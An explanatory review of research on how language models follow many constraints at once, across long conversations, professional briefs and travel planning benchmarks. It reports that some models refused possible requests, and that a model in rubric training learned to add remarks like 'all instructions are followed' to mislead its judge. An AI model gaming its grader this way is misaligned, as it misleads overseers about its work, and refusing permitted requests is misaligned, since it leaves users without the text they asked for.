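Overall, models can handle one or two more rules if they correct their own answers or get five tries. Five tries help only if the user can tell which answer followed all the rules. Code can easily check a word count, but tone is much harder to check.

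Rewriting the list of rules can also help, mostly with weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related rules, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. In requests with eight to 20 rules, GPT-5-mini then followed 11.0 percentage points more of the rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3 points more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself didn't benefit. Reordering the rules or making the list longer barely helped GPT-5-mini, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting. Even with the rewritten list, GPT-5-mini broke about two thirds of the rules when there were 20.

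### Refusals, cut-off answers and faulty checks

Some of the failures in Vasileva's test have little to do with following rules. The most serious problem is the output limit, which for most models was 4,096 tokens per answer, including their reasoning. Some models reached it before they finished. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under this limit and second when Vasileva raised it to 16,384 tokens. In the planning experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at three rules, and a larger limit alone moved that point to five.

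The published ranking isn't a fair comparison because it gives Claude 4.7 Opus the higher reasoning limit and most other models the lower one. In Vasileva's test, 12 of 15 models did fall below half at three rules or fewer, but several of them might do better with a higher limit.

Refusals made up about half of the failures on possible requests for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and less than 1% for the Llama models. It makes sense to count a refusal as a failure, because the user doesn't get the text.

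The checking code also made mistakes. An audit of the earlier version found problems with about 10% of recorded failures. In many cases a model had avoided a letter throughout its essay and then broken the rule by adding a note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'". Vasileva fixed most of these problems before the final analysis, partly by grading only the text between the answer markers. One problem remains in the puzzles about putting items in order, where about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in a layout the code couldn't read.

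These problems make the exact limits doubtful, especially for models that reason at length, but the general decline remains. Harada et al. and Xu et al. also found it with different rules and models.

### Why required words are easier

The best model that Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested in 2025 could fit more than 300 required words into one report, and newer models can fit thousands. Yet GPT-5.5 usually breaks at least one rule when given seven of different kinds. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the required-word tests report the share of words included rather than how often a model includes all of them.

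Reliability also depends on the kind of rule. In Vasileva's test, including given words was one of the rules chatbots followed most reliably, even when it was combined with others. The texts in the test are also much shorter than a business report. When a request sets an exact length, it is only 40 to 60 words, so almost any change made to follow one rule can break another.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that how much of the text a rule covers can matter more than the number of rules. The researchers asked models to write documents from an outline, with each rule tied to one section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. They also tested requests without an outline, which had only about a tenth as many rules, but every rule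 applied to the whole text. The scores below are weighted per-constraint rates, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Rules tied to sections | Rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did well with dozens of rules as long as each applied to its own section, and adding rules to other sections hardly affected them. GPT-5 nano showed the opposite pattern. Goldstein and colleagues warn that the two kinds of request aren't on the same scale of difficulty. Their judge model was also far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

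Several of these models are newer than any in Vasileva's test, and no one seems to have repeated it on them. Their scores on rules for the whole text suggest that mixed rules are still a problem, although a weighted average can't show how many rules they could meet at once. People using a strong model may get better results if they tie a rule to one part of the text where possible, such as by asking for a term three times in the introduction instead of three times anywhere.

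## Rules to be kept during another task or a long conversation

Chatbots can also break a single easy rule during another task or in a long conversation. Someone might ask for an answer without commas and then add a maths problem, or set a rule in their first message and expect the chatbot to follow it fifty messages later.

### A formatting rule alongside a second task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, used over 8,000 prompts to study how an extra task affects whether models follow a rule. Mittal took 90 requests from IFEval, each with a writing task and a rule that code could check, and added a second task after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The table shows how often three models followed the rule. All three now have newer versions.

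| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One school maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 82.4% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

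Compliance fell in every case, by between 1 and 21 percentage points (Mittal's summary gives 2% to 21%). But it didn't consistently fall further on harder tasks. o4-mini's compliance was lower with three maths problems than with five, while DeepSeek's was lower with five. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 56% to 80% for DeepSeek's lowest figure.

The type of rule mattered more. When Mittal added one maths problem, DeepSeek's success rate at ending its answer with a given phrase fell by 50 percentage points, as did Llama's at writing the whole answer in JSON. Compliance with bans on particular words barely changed. There were only six requests for each type of rule, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one of these figures.

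Mittal compares the pattern to prospective memory, people's ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. A ban on commas applies throughout the response, whereas a required closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else.

A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the models interpreted the rule as covering only the first task. One request was for a rap that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, followed by a news summary. o4-mini ended the rap correctly and then wrote the summary underneath. Another request was for exactly three dog names as bullet points, followed by the solution to a maths problem. The model gave three names but also used dashes to set out its calculation. The code counted those as extra bullet points, though most people would be happy with the answer.

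Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model got the added task right but broke a rule that it had followed without that task. Mittal classified 169 of them as following the rule in one part of the answer but not in another. Confusion about which parts a rule covers would explain this. It would also explain why models did so badly at ending with a required phrase, since a model that applied the rule only to the first task would write its answer to the second task after the phrase. But it can't explain every failure, because one request banned commas "in your response" and DeepSeek still used two in its maths.

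Mittal also tried a version of the prompt that put the rule under a heading in capital letters and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance rose to 90–100% for every model and task. However, this version also left out the original writing task, so there was only one task and it was fairly clear what the rule covered. With one maths problem, the models' answers were about half as long as before.

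A separate experiment by Mittal is a fairer test of the reminder because it compared prompts of the same kind with and without it. These prompts had one to five rules. The reminder raised the all-constraints rate by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but it made results worse for some combinations of rules and tasks. Adding three maths problems to these prompts lowered the rate by 11 to 18 points. So a second task seems to make rules harder to follow, but a general reminder probably helps much less than the first experiment suggests.

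### When a rule makes the task harder

A rule can also make the model worse at the task. Mittal reports that a formatting rule cut o4-mini's accuracy on school maths from 93% to 27%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 93% is an average over single trivia, multiple-choice and maths questions without a rule, while the 27% is for three maths problems in a row with a rule. On a single maths problem with a rule, o4-mini scored 86%.

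Three problems shouldn't be that hard, and the model scored higher with five (54%) than with three (27%), which is odd if the formatting rule was using up its capacity. The output limit of 2,048 tokens probably doesn't explain the drop, because about 96% of the answers to the three problems followed their formatting rule, and many cut-off answers would have broken it. The scoring may have contributed, since the code took the last number in a response as the answer. The drop to 27% is therefore poor evidence that formatting rules ruin a model's arithmetic.

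*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* has a better design. The researchers gave each model about 2,500 tasks in maths, programming and answering questions that require combining several facts, and kept only the ones it solved. They extracted five constraints from each correct answer, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure, and gave the model the same task again with those constraints added.

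For example, suppose a model correctly works out the price of a ticket in 60 words, using two equations. The new request asks for the price again, in 60 words and with two equations. The model has already done all of this at once, so in principle it should succeed every time. The table shows how often some of the models succeeded.

| Model | Maths | Combining facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
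| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Some of this loss is not caused by the constraints. The researchers kept only tasks the models had solved, and some of those solutions were lucky, so almost any change to the request will lower the score. They checked this on maths with six models by making the problems longer without adding constraints. This lowered scores by 2 to 7 points, compared with 9 to 14 for the constraints. The researchers call the effect of length negligible, but for four of the six models it was about half as large as the effect of the constraints. They did no such check for programming, where the losses were largest.

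The constraints may also be harder to meet than they look. The first answer happened to be 60 words long, but the second is required to be, and models have difficulty producing exact lengths. When the researchers added only one constraint at a time, length constraints reduced performance the most on average, closely followed by keyword constraints.

Still, the remaining loss seems real, and a test that checks only the constraints would miss it. In a version with one to 16 required keywords, models included over 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the maths problems they had solved before. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords. Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second made little difference.

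### One rule for fifty turns

In a long conversation, the model must keep following a rule while the user moves on to other questions. *SEQUOR* tests this with 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as avoiding the word "and" or speaking in a Shakespearean style. Each of 200 imaginary users asks 50 questions about their day, and a judge model checks every answer against all the rules in force. The researchers tested eleven models, mostly small or medium-sized ones that anyone can download.

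With one rule, the share of fully compliant answers fell by an average of 26 percentage points between the first turn and the fiftieth. It fell by 38 points with three rules given at the start, and by 65 with three rules introduced ten turns apart. The paper's headline figure for one rule, a drop of more than 11%, is much smaller than the average drop, though two models fell by less than 11%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, lost 10.5 points with one rule and 24 with three.

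The drop of 65 points is partly due to the design, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. But even with all three rules in force, models did worse than in conversations that had all three from the start. Someone who knows their rules in advance should therefore state them together.

In some of the conversations, the user cancelled the old rule and gave a new one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its original level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following rules. Accuracy then fell again, often faster than it had after the first turn.

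When a conversation became too long for a model to read at once, the software removed the oldest messages, which could include the rule. This may have contributed to the decline in accuracy, but it can't be the main reason, because accuracy still fell by 27 points in another set of conversations where every rule in force was at most about 15 turns old.

An earlier benchmark, Multi-IF from 2024, found a similar decline over only three turns. According to Kutomanov, all 14 models got worse with each turn, and o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. However, each turn also added a rule, so the growing number of rules could explain the decline. *SEQUOR* avoids this problem with its single-rule conversations.

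### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often don't state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a request arrives gradually. They split ordinary test questions into pieces and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user wants to know how much profit a friend made on a house. The purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value each come in a separate message.

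Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when a request was spread over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when the same pieces came as a list in a single message, so splitting the request into pieces explains little of the drop. The scoring even favoured the conversations, since a model could try an answer after each message and only its best attempt counted.

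Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. They measured a model's ability by the 90th percentile of its scores on a question, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability was only 16% lower in conversations, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable even when the request was split over just two messages.

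The researchers found that models often answer too early. In the house example, a model might guess the cost of the repairs, calculate a profit, and then keep adjusting that calculation when it should start again. The performance of reasoning models fell about as much as that of the others. They also wrote longer replies, which gave them more room for unfounded assumptions.

Newer models still have this problem, though it seems to be shrinking. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o.

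### Distance, early mistakes and divided attention

One explanation for these failures is that a rule loses influence as more text comes between it and the answer. This fits *SEQUOR*, where models followed a newly stated rule well at any point in the conversation. Kutomanov also describes MMMT-IF, a test with conversations of up to 20 turns about images. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the per-constraint rate by 22.3 points, so the models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking.

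Laban and colleagues argue that models make wrong assumptions early in a conversation and then rely on them. The distance between an instruction and the reply doesn't explain their results well, because most of their conversations were under 8,000 tokens and problems appeared with as few as two messages.

Li and colleagues tested that idea. They took finished conversations, kept all the user's messages, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong.

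The overall gain was small because there were more successes than failures to begin with. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, while the average gap between single messages and conversations was about 19 points, so most of the loss remained even when the model couldn't see its earlier mistakes. The effect varied widely between tasks. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when the model had to write commands for other software, but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

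Removing the replies also shortens the conversation, so Li and colleagues tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two methods, the short replacements added 6.9 points and the long ones 6.8, so the gain came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the conversation.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one of the replacements improved the final score. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and repeating a replacement didn't always give the same result. Whether a replacement helped had almost no relation to how close the reply was to the end of the conversation, which is further evidence against distance as the cause.

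Neither explanation covers the interference experiment, where everything is in one short prompt. Mittal suggests that the task and the rule compete for influence over what the model writes next. The interference paper looked for signs of this by measuring attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes. In seven models, attention to the constraints was higher in failed maths answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This fits the idea of competition, but the failure could instead cause the extra attention, since a model whose solution has already gone wrong might refer back to the constraints more. Changing the attention directly would be a better test.

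So different failures probably have different causes, and the failures in *SEQUOR* may have two. As the conversation goes on, the rule gets further back and more of the model's own answers come after it. An answer that breaks the rule can lead the model to break it again. Replacing the answers that break the rule with ones that follow it would show how much each cause matters, but no one seems to have tried this.

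### Reminders and fresh starts

Repeating the requirements helps more than a general reminder. In Laban and colleagues' test, a simulated user gave the model a request in pieces over several messages. Results improved by 15% to 20% when every message repeated all the earlier pieces. Adding a final message that restated everything and told the model its earlier answers were wrong also helped. Neither method did as well as giving the whole request at once. Warning the model in advance that the request would arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%, and reducing the randomness of its answers to the minimum still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs.

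Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to collect all the requirements into one message, then pasting that message into a new conversation. This is good advice for a request that has changed along the way, because it leaves the early mistakes behind. It is less convenient for a rule that applies to a series of questions, where restating the rule every few messages will probably work better than relying on the first message. When a single prompt contains two tasks, the user should also say whether the rule covers both, since many of the failures that Mittal found could be misunderstandings about which task the rule applied to.

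## Professional briefs with conditional and unstated requirements

A ban on commas means the same thing whatever else a request contains. In professional work, requirements often depend on each other, apply only in some cases, or go unstated because any competent person would know them. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, released a benchmark called ComplexConstraints in 2026 to test how well chatbots handle such work. It has 75 requests, and their rubrics contain 1,559 criteria in total, or about 21 per request. The number ranges from 10 to 40 according to the company's own paper, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, and from 15 to 40 according to its launch page. Surge AI distinguishes six kinds of constraint:

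| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stay within a budget |
| Negative | Don't reveal anything the company hasn't publicly filed |
| Conditional | Refund customers automatically if their balance is low, unless their fraud score is too high |
| Multistep | Convert an expense at the right exchange rate, then apply the company's daily limit |
| Planning | Fit a film shoot around five actors, daylight, travel and equipment rental |
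| Implicit | Don't assign staff to prepare pork if their religion forbids it |

Several kinds of requirement can apply to the same decision. In one request, a team of six has £3,000 to furnish a new office, and everyone except the boss has a limit of £500. Desk plants come out of the £3,000 but don't count towards anyone's limit, and one employee has a medical need that may require more expensive furniture. If the boss is one of the six and the other five spend £500 each, only £500 is left for the boss's furniture and the plants. A model that checks each person's spending separately could easily miss that the total is over £3,000.

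### Dividing up a summer camp

Another task asks the model to act as a camp counsellor with more than 30 campers and strict rules about separating siblings and meeting medical needs. Surge AI only outlines the task, but an invented version shows why it is hard.

Suppose a camp divides 32 campers into four groups of eight, each with one counsellor. Siblings must be in different groups. Campers who carry an adrenaline pen for a severe allergy must be with Ana, the only counsellor trained to use one. If a group goes canoeing, everyone in it must be able to swim.

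A first draft puts Leo, who carries a pen, in Ben's group. Moving him to Ana's group satisfies the medical rule, but his sister Mia is already there, so she has to leave. She can't take Leo's old place, because Ben's group is going canoeing and she can't swim. She can join Dev's group, but that leaves it with nine campers and Ben's with seven. Someone must then move from Dev's group to Ben's, and that camper must be able to swim, carry no pen, and have no sibling in Ben's group.

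There are only four rules, counting the one on group size, but fixing one mistake affected all of them. A sensible planner would place the campers with pens first, because they have only one option, and then fill the remaining places with the campers who can go anywhere. According to Surge AI, a small model ignored the hardest rules in the real task, but after training on similar requests it dealt with the strict limits first and checked the group sizes. The company chose this single example, so it illustrates the skill but is weak evidence that the training works.

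### Scores in 2026

In early June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best all-constraints rate on ComplexConstraints, at 40.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.7%, and GPT-5.4 only 4.9%. By late November, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page listed six models above 70%, led by Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7%. The gap between first and sixth place is fewer than three of the 75 requests, so the order of those six models means little.

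These rates exaggerate differences in how well models follow single constraints. If each request has 21 constraints and failures are independent, GPT-5.4 would need to meet each constraint about 87% of the time to get its score, and GPT-5.5 about 96%. The best score in June corresponds to about 95.8%, and the best in November to about 98.6%. That would still be a large improvement, with the best model in November breaking constraints about a third as often as the best model in June.

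Surge AI designed the test, runs the ranking and sells the kind of data that could raise a model's score, so a rerun by someone else would be valuable. It also published the requests and criteria under an open licence, so some newer models may have been trained on them.

The scores are also a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would fail an ordinary work request. Mehta and colleagues write that the difficulty arises naturally from realistic requests, but they describe adjusting the tasks until leading models succeeded only some of the time.

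### Two earlier tests

Surge AI also supplied the requests and rubrics for AdvancedIF, Meta's 2025 set of expert-written conversations. The constraints are simpler, and conversations average six to ten criteria, depending on their type. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a list of hikes in the Ozarks. The answer lists eight hikes in the right order and gives their times in the right format, but it fails because the headers are only bold, not also italic and underlined.

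GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of conversations, averaged over the three types. Its score was 86.9% when all the instructions came in one message, 73.9% when some came from earlier in the conversation, and 72.8% when they were in the developer's standing instructions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 74.7%. Surge AI now considers the best models to have largely mastered this kind of constraint, but gives no newer scores. As with ComplexConstraints, the requests were selected for difficulty, since He and colleagues kept only those on which a model had failed.

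*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions from 50 real AI agents, which are systems that let a language model carry out tasks with other software. Forty came from public collections, including those of the coding tool Cursor, and ten from companies. Combining the instructions with user requests produced 707 test items, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best model met all the constraints in 27.2% of the items. The table shows four of the models, all now old.

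| Model | Plainly stated constraints met | Conditional constraints met | Constraints shown by example met | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 80.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 82.7% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 87.0% | 22.2% |

The values in the last column are surprisingly high. o1-mini met 59.8% of all constraints, so if failures were independent, it would meet twelve at once only about 0.2% of the time. The values are higher partly because the items vary so much. Models almost never met every constraint when the instructions were longer than 6,000 words, so they must have done much better on the short ones. The researchers also left out conditional constraints that didn't apply, which shortened some of the lists.

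No one seems to have published AgentIF scores for current models. The closest recent test is Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md, in which agents must follow a 100-page company handbook while they work. Three models tied for first place in late November, with 52.3%. This suggests that long sets of workplace rules are still difficult, though the tasks are too different to treat the score as progress from 27.2%.

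### Recognizing when a rule applies

Models scored lowest in the table on conditional constraints. A model may break one because it doesn't recognize that the condition applies, or it may recognize this and still not do what the rule requires. To tell these failures apart, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had broken, removed the conditions and asked the models to follow the remaining rules. If a model then succeeded, the researchers attributed its earlier failure to the condition.

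By this measure, over 30% of the failures came from misjudging the condition. The true share may be lower, because some models might have succeeded on a second try even with the condition left in. Most of the failures remained after the condition was removed, so conditions explain only part of the problem.

The test also doesn't penalize a model for applying a rule when it shouldn't, because it only scores rules whose conditions are met. For example, a customer service agent that refunds everyone would satisfy a rule to refund customers with low balances.

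About a quarter of the AgentIF instructions also contain rules about other rules, such as which takes priority or which one of several to follow. Models generally did worst when they had to follow one of several rules and ignore the rest. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rule about choosing may seem to contradict the rules it refers to.

Unstated requirements can be easier to meet than stated ones. Models did best on constraints shown only through sample answers, probably because continuing a visible pattern is close to what language models first learn to do. Other unstated requirements depend on knowledge that the request doesn't supply, such as working out that a cook who doesn't eat pork shouldn't prepare it. A sample answer may therefore work better than a description for a requirement about layout or style.

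### Requests that contradict themselves

If Leo and Mia both carried adrenaline pens, the camp's rules would be impossible to follow. The counsellor should probably keep them both with Ana and tell the organizer why. *ConInstruct*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by He, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether models warn users about such conflicts. It took 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added constraints that contradicted existing ones. One email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

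Models were good at finding the conflicts when the researchers asked whether there were any. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 0.915 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.873. But when models were given the requests without that question, they often didn't mention the conflicts. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without any warning 97.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, telling the user about them in 45% of cases, usually by asking what the user wanted and sometimes by making its own choice and explaining it. With five or six conflicts, it asked 83% of the time.

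A model that finds a contradiction when told to look for one may still miss it while writing an email, just as people often miss mistakes in a text until someone asks them to proofread it. Finding the contradiction when asked therefore doesn't show that the model had detected it earlier and left it out of the email.

The F1 scores also hide many false alarms. On five of the nine types of conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.885, which is what a model would score if it found all 100 conflicts but also reported conflicts in 26 of the 100 requests that had none. If it warned users every time it suspected a conflict, it would interrupt about a quarter of the people whose requests were fine.

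Something similar happened when the researchers told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of requests with a conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of those without one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 28%. Users with a long brief may do better to ask for a list of contradictions before making the request, since they can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

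The order of contradictory rules also matters. GPT-4o met the original constraints 87% of the time when nothing contradicted them, 65% when the contradictory rule came earlier in the request, and 44% when it came later. A correction therefore works better at the end of a brief than at the beginning, but deleting the old rule is safer.

### Whether a rubric can measure nuance

Rubrics cover rules that code can't check, and they can also catch errors that a judge model might miss when asked for a general verdict. If a chatbot overlooks the religious rules about pork, a judge trained on similar text may overlook them too and approve the rota. A criterion that names the employees who can't prepare pork removes this problem, because the judge only has to look up their shifts.

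The person writing a rubric can still misread a request. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing a Spanish article on economics. A careless rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. To avoid this, Surge AI's experts read several models' answers and restate what the user wants before they write criteria. Reading the answers first probably helps them spot common mistakes, but it could make them overlook something that every model left out.

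Experts can also disagree about which requirements are too obvious to state. One restaurant manager might think that a good rota shares the late shifts evenly, while another would leave that to the owner. For ComplexConstraints, a second expert reviewed each rubric and a senior reviewer settled disputes. This produces a consistent rubric, but an answer that fits the overruled expert's view still fails. The experts also labelled each criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. Separate scores for these groups would be more informative than the single overall score, which doesn't show how often models miss an unstated requirement.

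Models could write the rubrics more cheaply, but they seem to miss much of what experts notice. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones, using the same judge.

The judge can misapply even a good criterion. One rubric said that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted. To catch such problems, the experts grade an answer themselves and check that the judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too.

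Small grading errors still matter when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, it will fail about a third of perfect answers on a task with 21 criteria (1 − 0.98^21). The error rate on ComplexConstraints could be higher or lower, and the judge may also pass some bad answers. But with the best models scoring above 70%, some of the remaining failures could be grading errors, and people would have to check the rejected answers to find out how many.

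The best response to a vague request may be a question. ComplexConstraints allows the model only one reply, so a model that asked the restaurant owner about late shifts would fail almost every criterion. He and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out requests with an ambiguous purpose. This makes grading more reliable but excludes many of the cases where judgement matters most. A better test would let the model ask, have a simulated user reply, and grade both the final answer and whether the question was necessary.

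Some newer tests leave more for the model to work out. In a Surge AI test of legal work, agents must determine what a client actually needs. The best score in late November was 41.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. In a similar test of tax work, the best was 15.6%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The assignments are long, with many opportunities for other mistakes, so the low scores can't be attributed to unstated needs alone.

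### Training on rubrics

Training a model on rubrics can improve its performance on new requests, which suggests that rubrics capture more than the quirks of one test. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 requests like those in ComplexConstraints and rewarded it for the share of criteria it met. Its per-constraint rate on new requests of the same kind rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model from the same family, about 60 times larger, scored 73.9% without this training.

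The model also improved on other tests. Its all-constraints rate on AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, and its score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was in following instructions from earlier in the conversation, even though every training request was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time.

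MultiChallenge provides stronger evidence than AdvancedIF. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently designed, but Surge AI supplied its requests and rubrics too, so the model may partly have learned the company's style. The results also come from a single training run, and the paper doesn't compare the model with one that had the same amount of training on other data, so they show that the training helped but not that the experts' rubrics were the reason.

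He and colleagues found smaller gains with a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. They used rubrics written by a model that had learned from experts' examples. The all-constraints rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and the MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The IFEval score, already about 90%, barely changed.

In early experiments, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving it higher marks. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against this kind of self-praise and one against unfinished answers. They also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728.

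The two teams disagree about partial credit. Mehta et al. argue that a model learns more if it earns a larger reward for meeting 28 of 30 criteria than for meeting 15. He et al. got better results by rewarding only answers that met every criterion, averaging 58.1% on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6% for partial credit. Both could be right, because Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion about half the time and so had plenty of successes to learn from, while a small model facing 19 criteria would almost never earn a reward without partial credit.

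## Travel plans with a budget, dates and personal needs

Changing one part of a trip can force changes to others, just as moving one camper could in the summer camp example. Nearly every choice also uses up money and time that later choices need. In an example from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), one transport booking costs $474 and leaves $1,226 of a $1,700 budget for everything else. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local constraints, which concern one kind of booking (e.g. the hotel must accept pets), from global constraints, which involve several (e.g. a budget).

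### A plan that fails although every booking looks fine

Suppose two people want to take their dog to a city for three days and two nights. They have $800, need a hotel that accepts the dog, and won't fly. Food and tickets will cost $220 whatever else they choose. Both hotels in the table accept dogs.

| Option | Cost for the whole trip | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Train | $260 | None |
| Coach | $160 | Arrives late on the first evening |
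| Hire car | $340 | None |
| Central hotel | $340 | None |
| Hotel outside the city | $250 | Can't be reached without a car |

The obvious plan, the train and the central hotel, goes over the $800 budget. It avoids flying, the hotel takes dogs, and neither price looks unreasonable, but together they cost $600, and food and tickets cost another $220. The cheaper hotel would bring the total down to $730, but the train doesn't go there. Hiring a car to reach it raises the total to $810, which is still over budget.

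Of the six combinations, only the coach with the central hotel works, at $720, and they lose most of the first day. The overspending appeared when they came to pay for food, but fixing it meant changing the transport, which they had chosen first. A model that writes its plan from beginning to end has to detect the overspending and go back to change the earlier choice.

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) measured how often an agent that plans one step at a time stays within budget on five-day trips. The agent was within budget 98% of the time on the first day, 76% on the third and 42% on the fifth. They argue that the budget influences the agent less as search results and notes accumulate after it. That may be part of the reason, but a planner can also overspend without forgetting the budget. If the measure compares total spending so far with the whole budget, a plan that goes over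 on day three is still over on day five, so the rate would fall as more plans overspend.

### TravelPlanner in 2024

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and many later systems use it. For each request, the agent has to search a fixed database of about four million records, mostly flights, and produce a full plan.

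Code then checks up to 13 constraints. Five are demands a user might make about the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. The other eight are unstated common-sense rules. For example, each day's activities must be in the city where the traveller is, and a plan can't combine flights with driving one's own car.

GPT-4 met all the constraints in 0.6% of its plans, and the other four models never did. The tasks were possible, because 20 graduate students had together written a working plan for every request, taking an average of 12 minutes per plan. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, so that a model couldn't succeed just because the budget was generous.

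The 0.6% success rate reflects failures both to gather information and to turn it into a plan. Some agents repeated the same search or misused the search tools, so they never had the information they needed. But *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview succeeded only 10% of the time even when it was given all the information in advance, so planning was hard in itself. A few of the common-sense rules are also debatable. For example, a plan fails if it includes the same restaurant twice, which many travellers wouldn't mind.

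Later systems did much better by adding software around the model. Hao and colleagues and Bui and colleagues report these all-constraints rates:

| Approach | Model | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches and plans by itself | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Model receives all the information | o1-preview | 10% |
| Several agents check and revise the plan (ATLAS) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
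| Separate planners for each day share a ledger (HiMAP-Travel) | Qwen3-8B | 53% |
| External checkers report errors to the model (LLM-Modulo) | o1-preview | 65% |
| Model translates the request for a formal solver | Best of three 2024 models | 94% |

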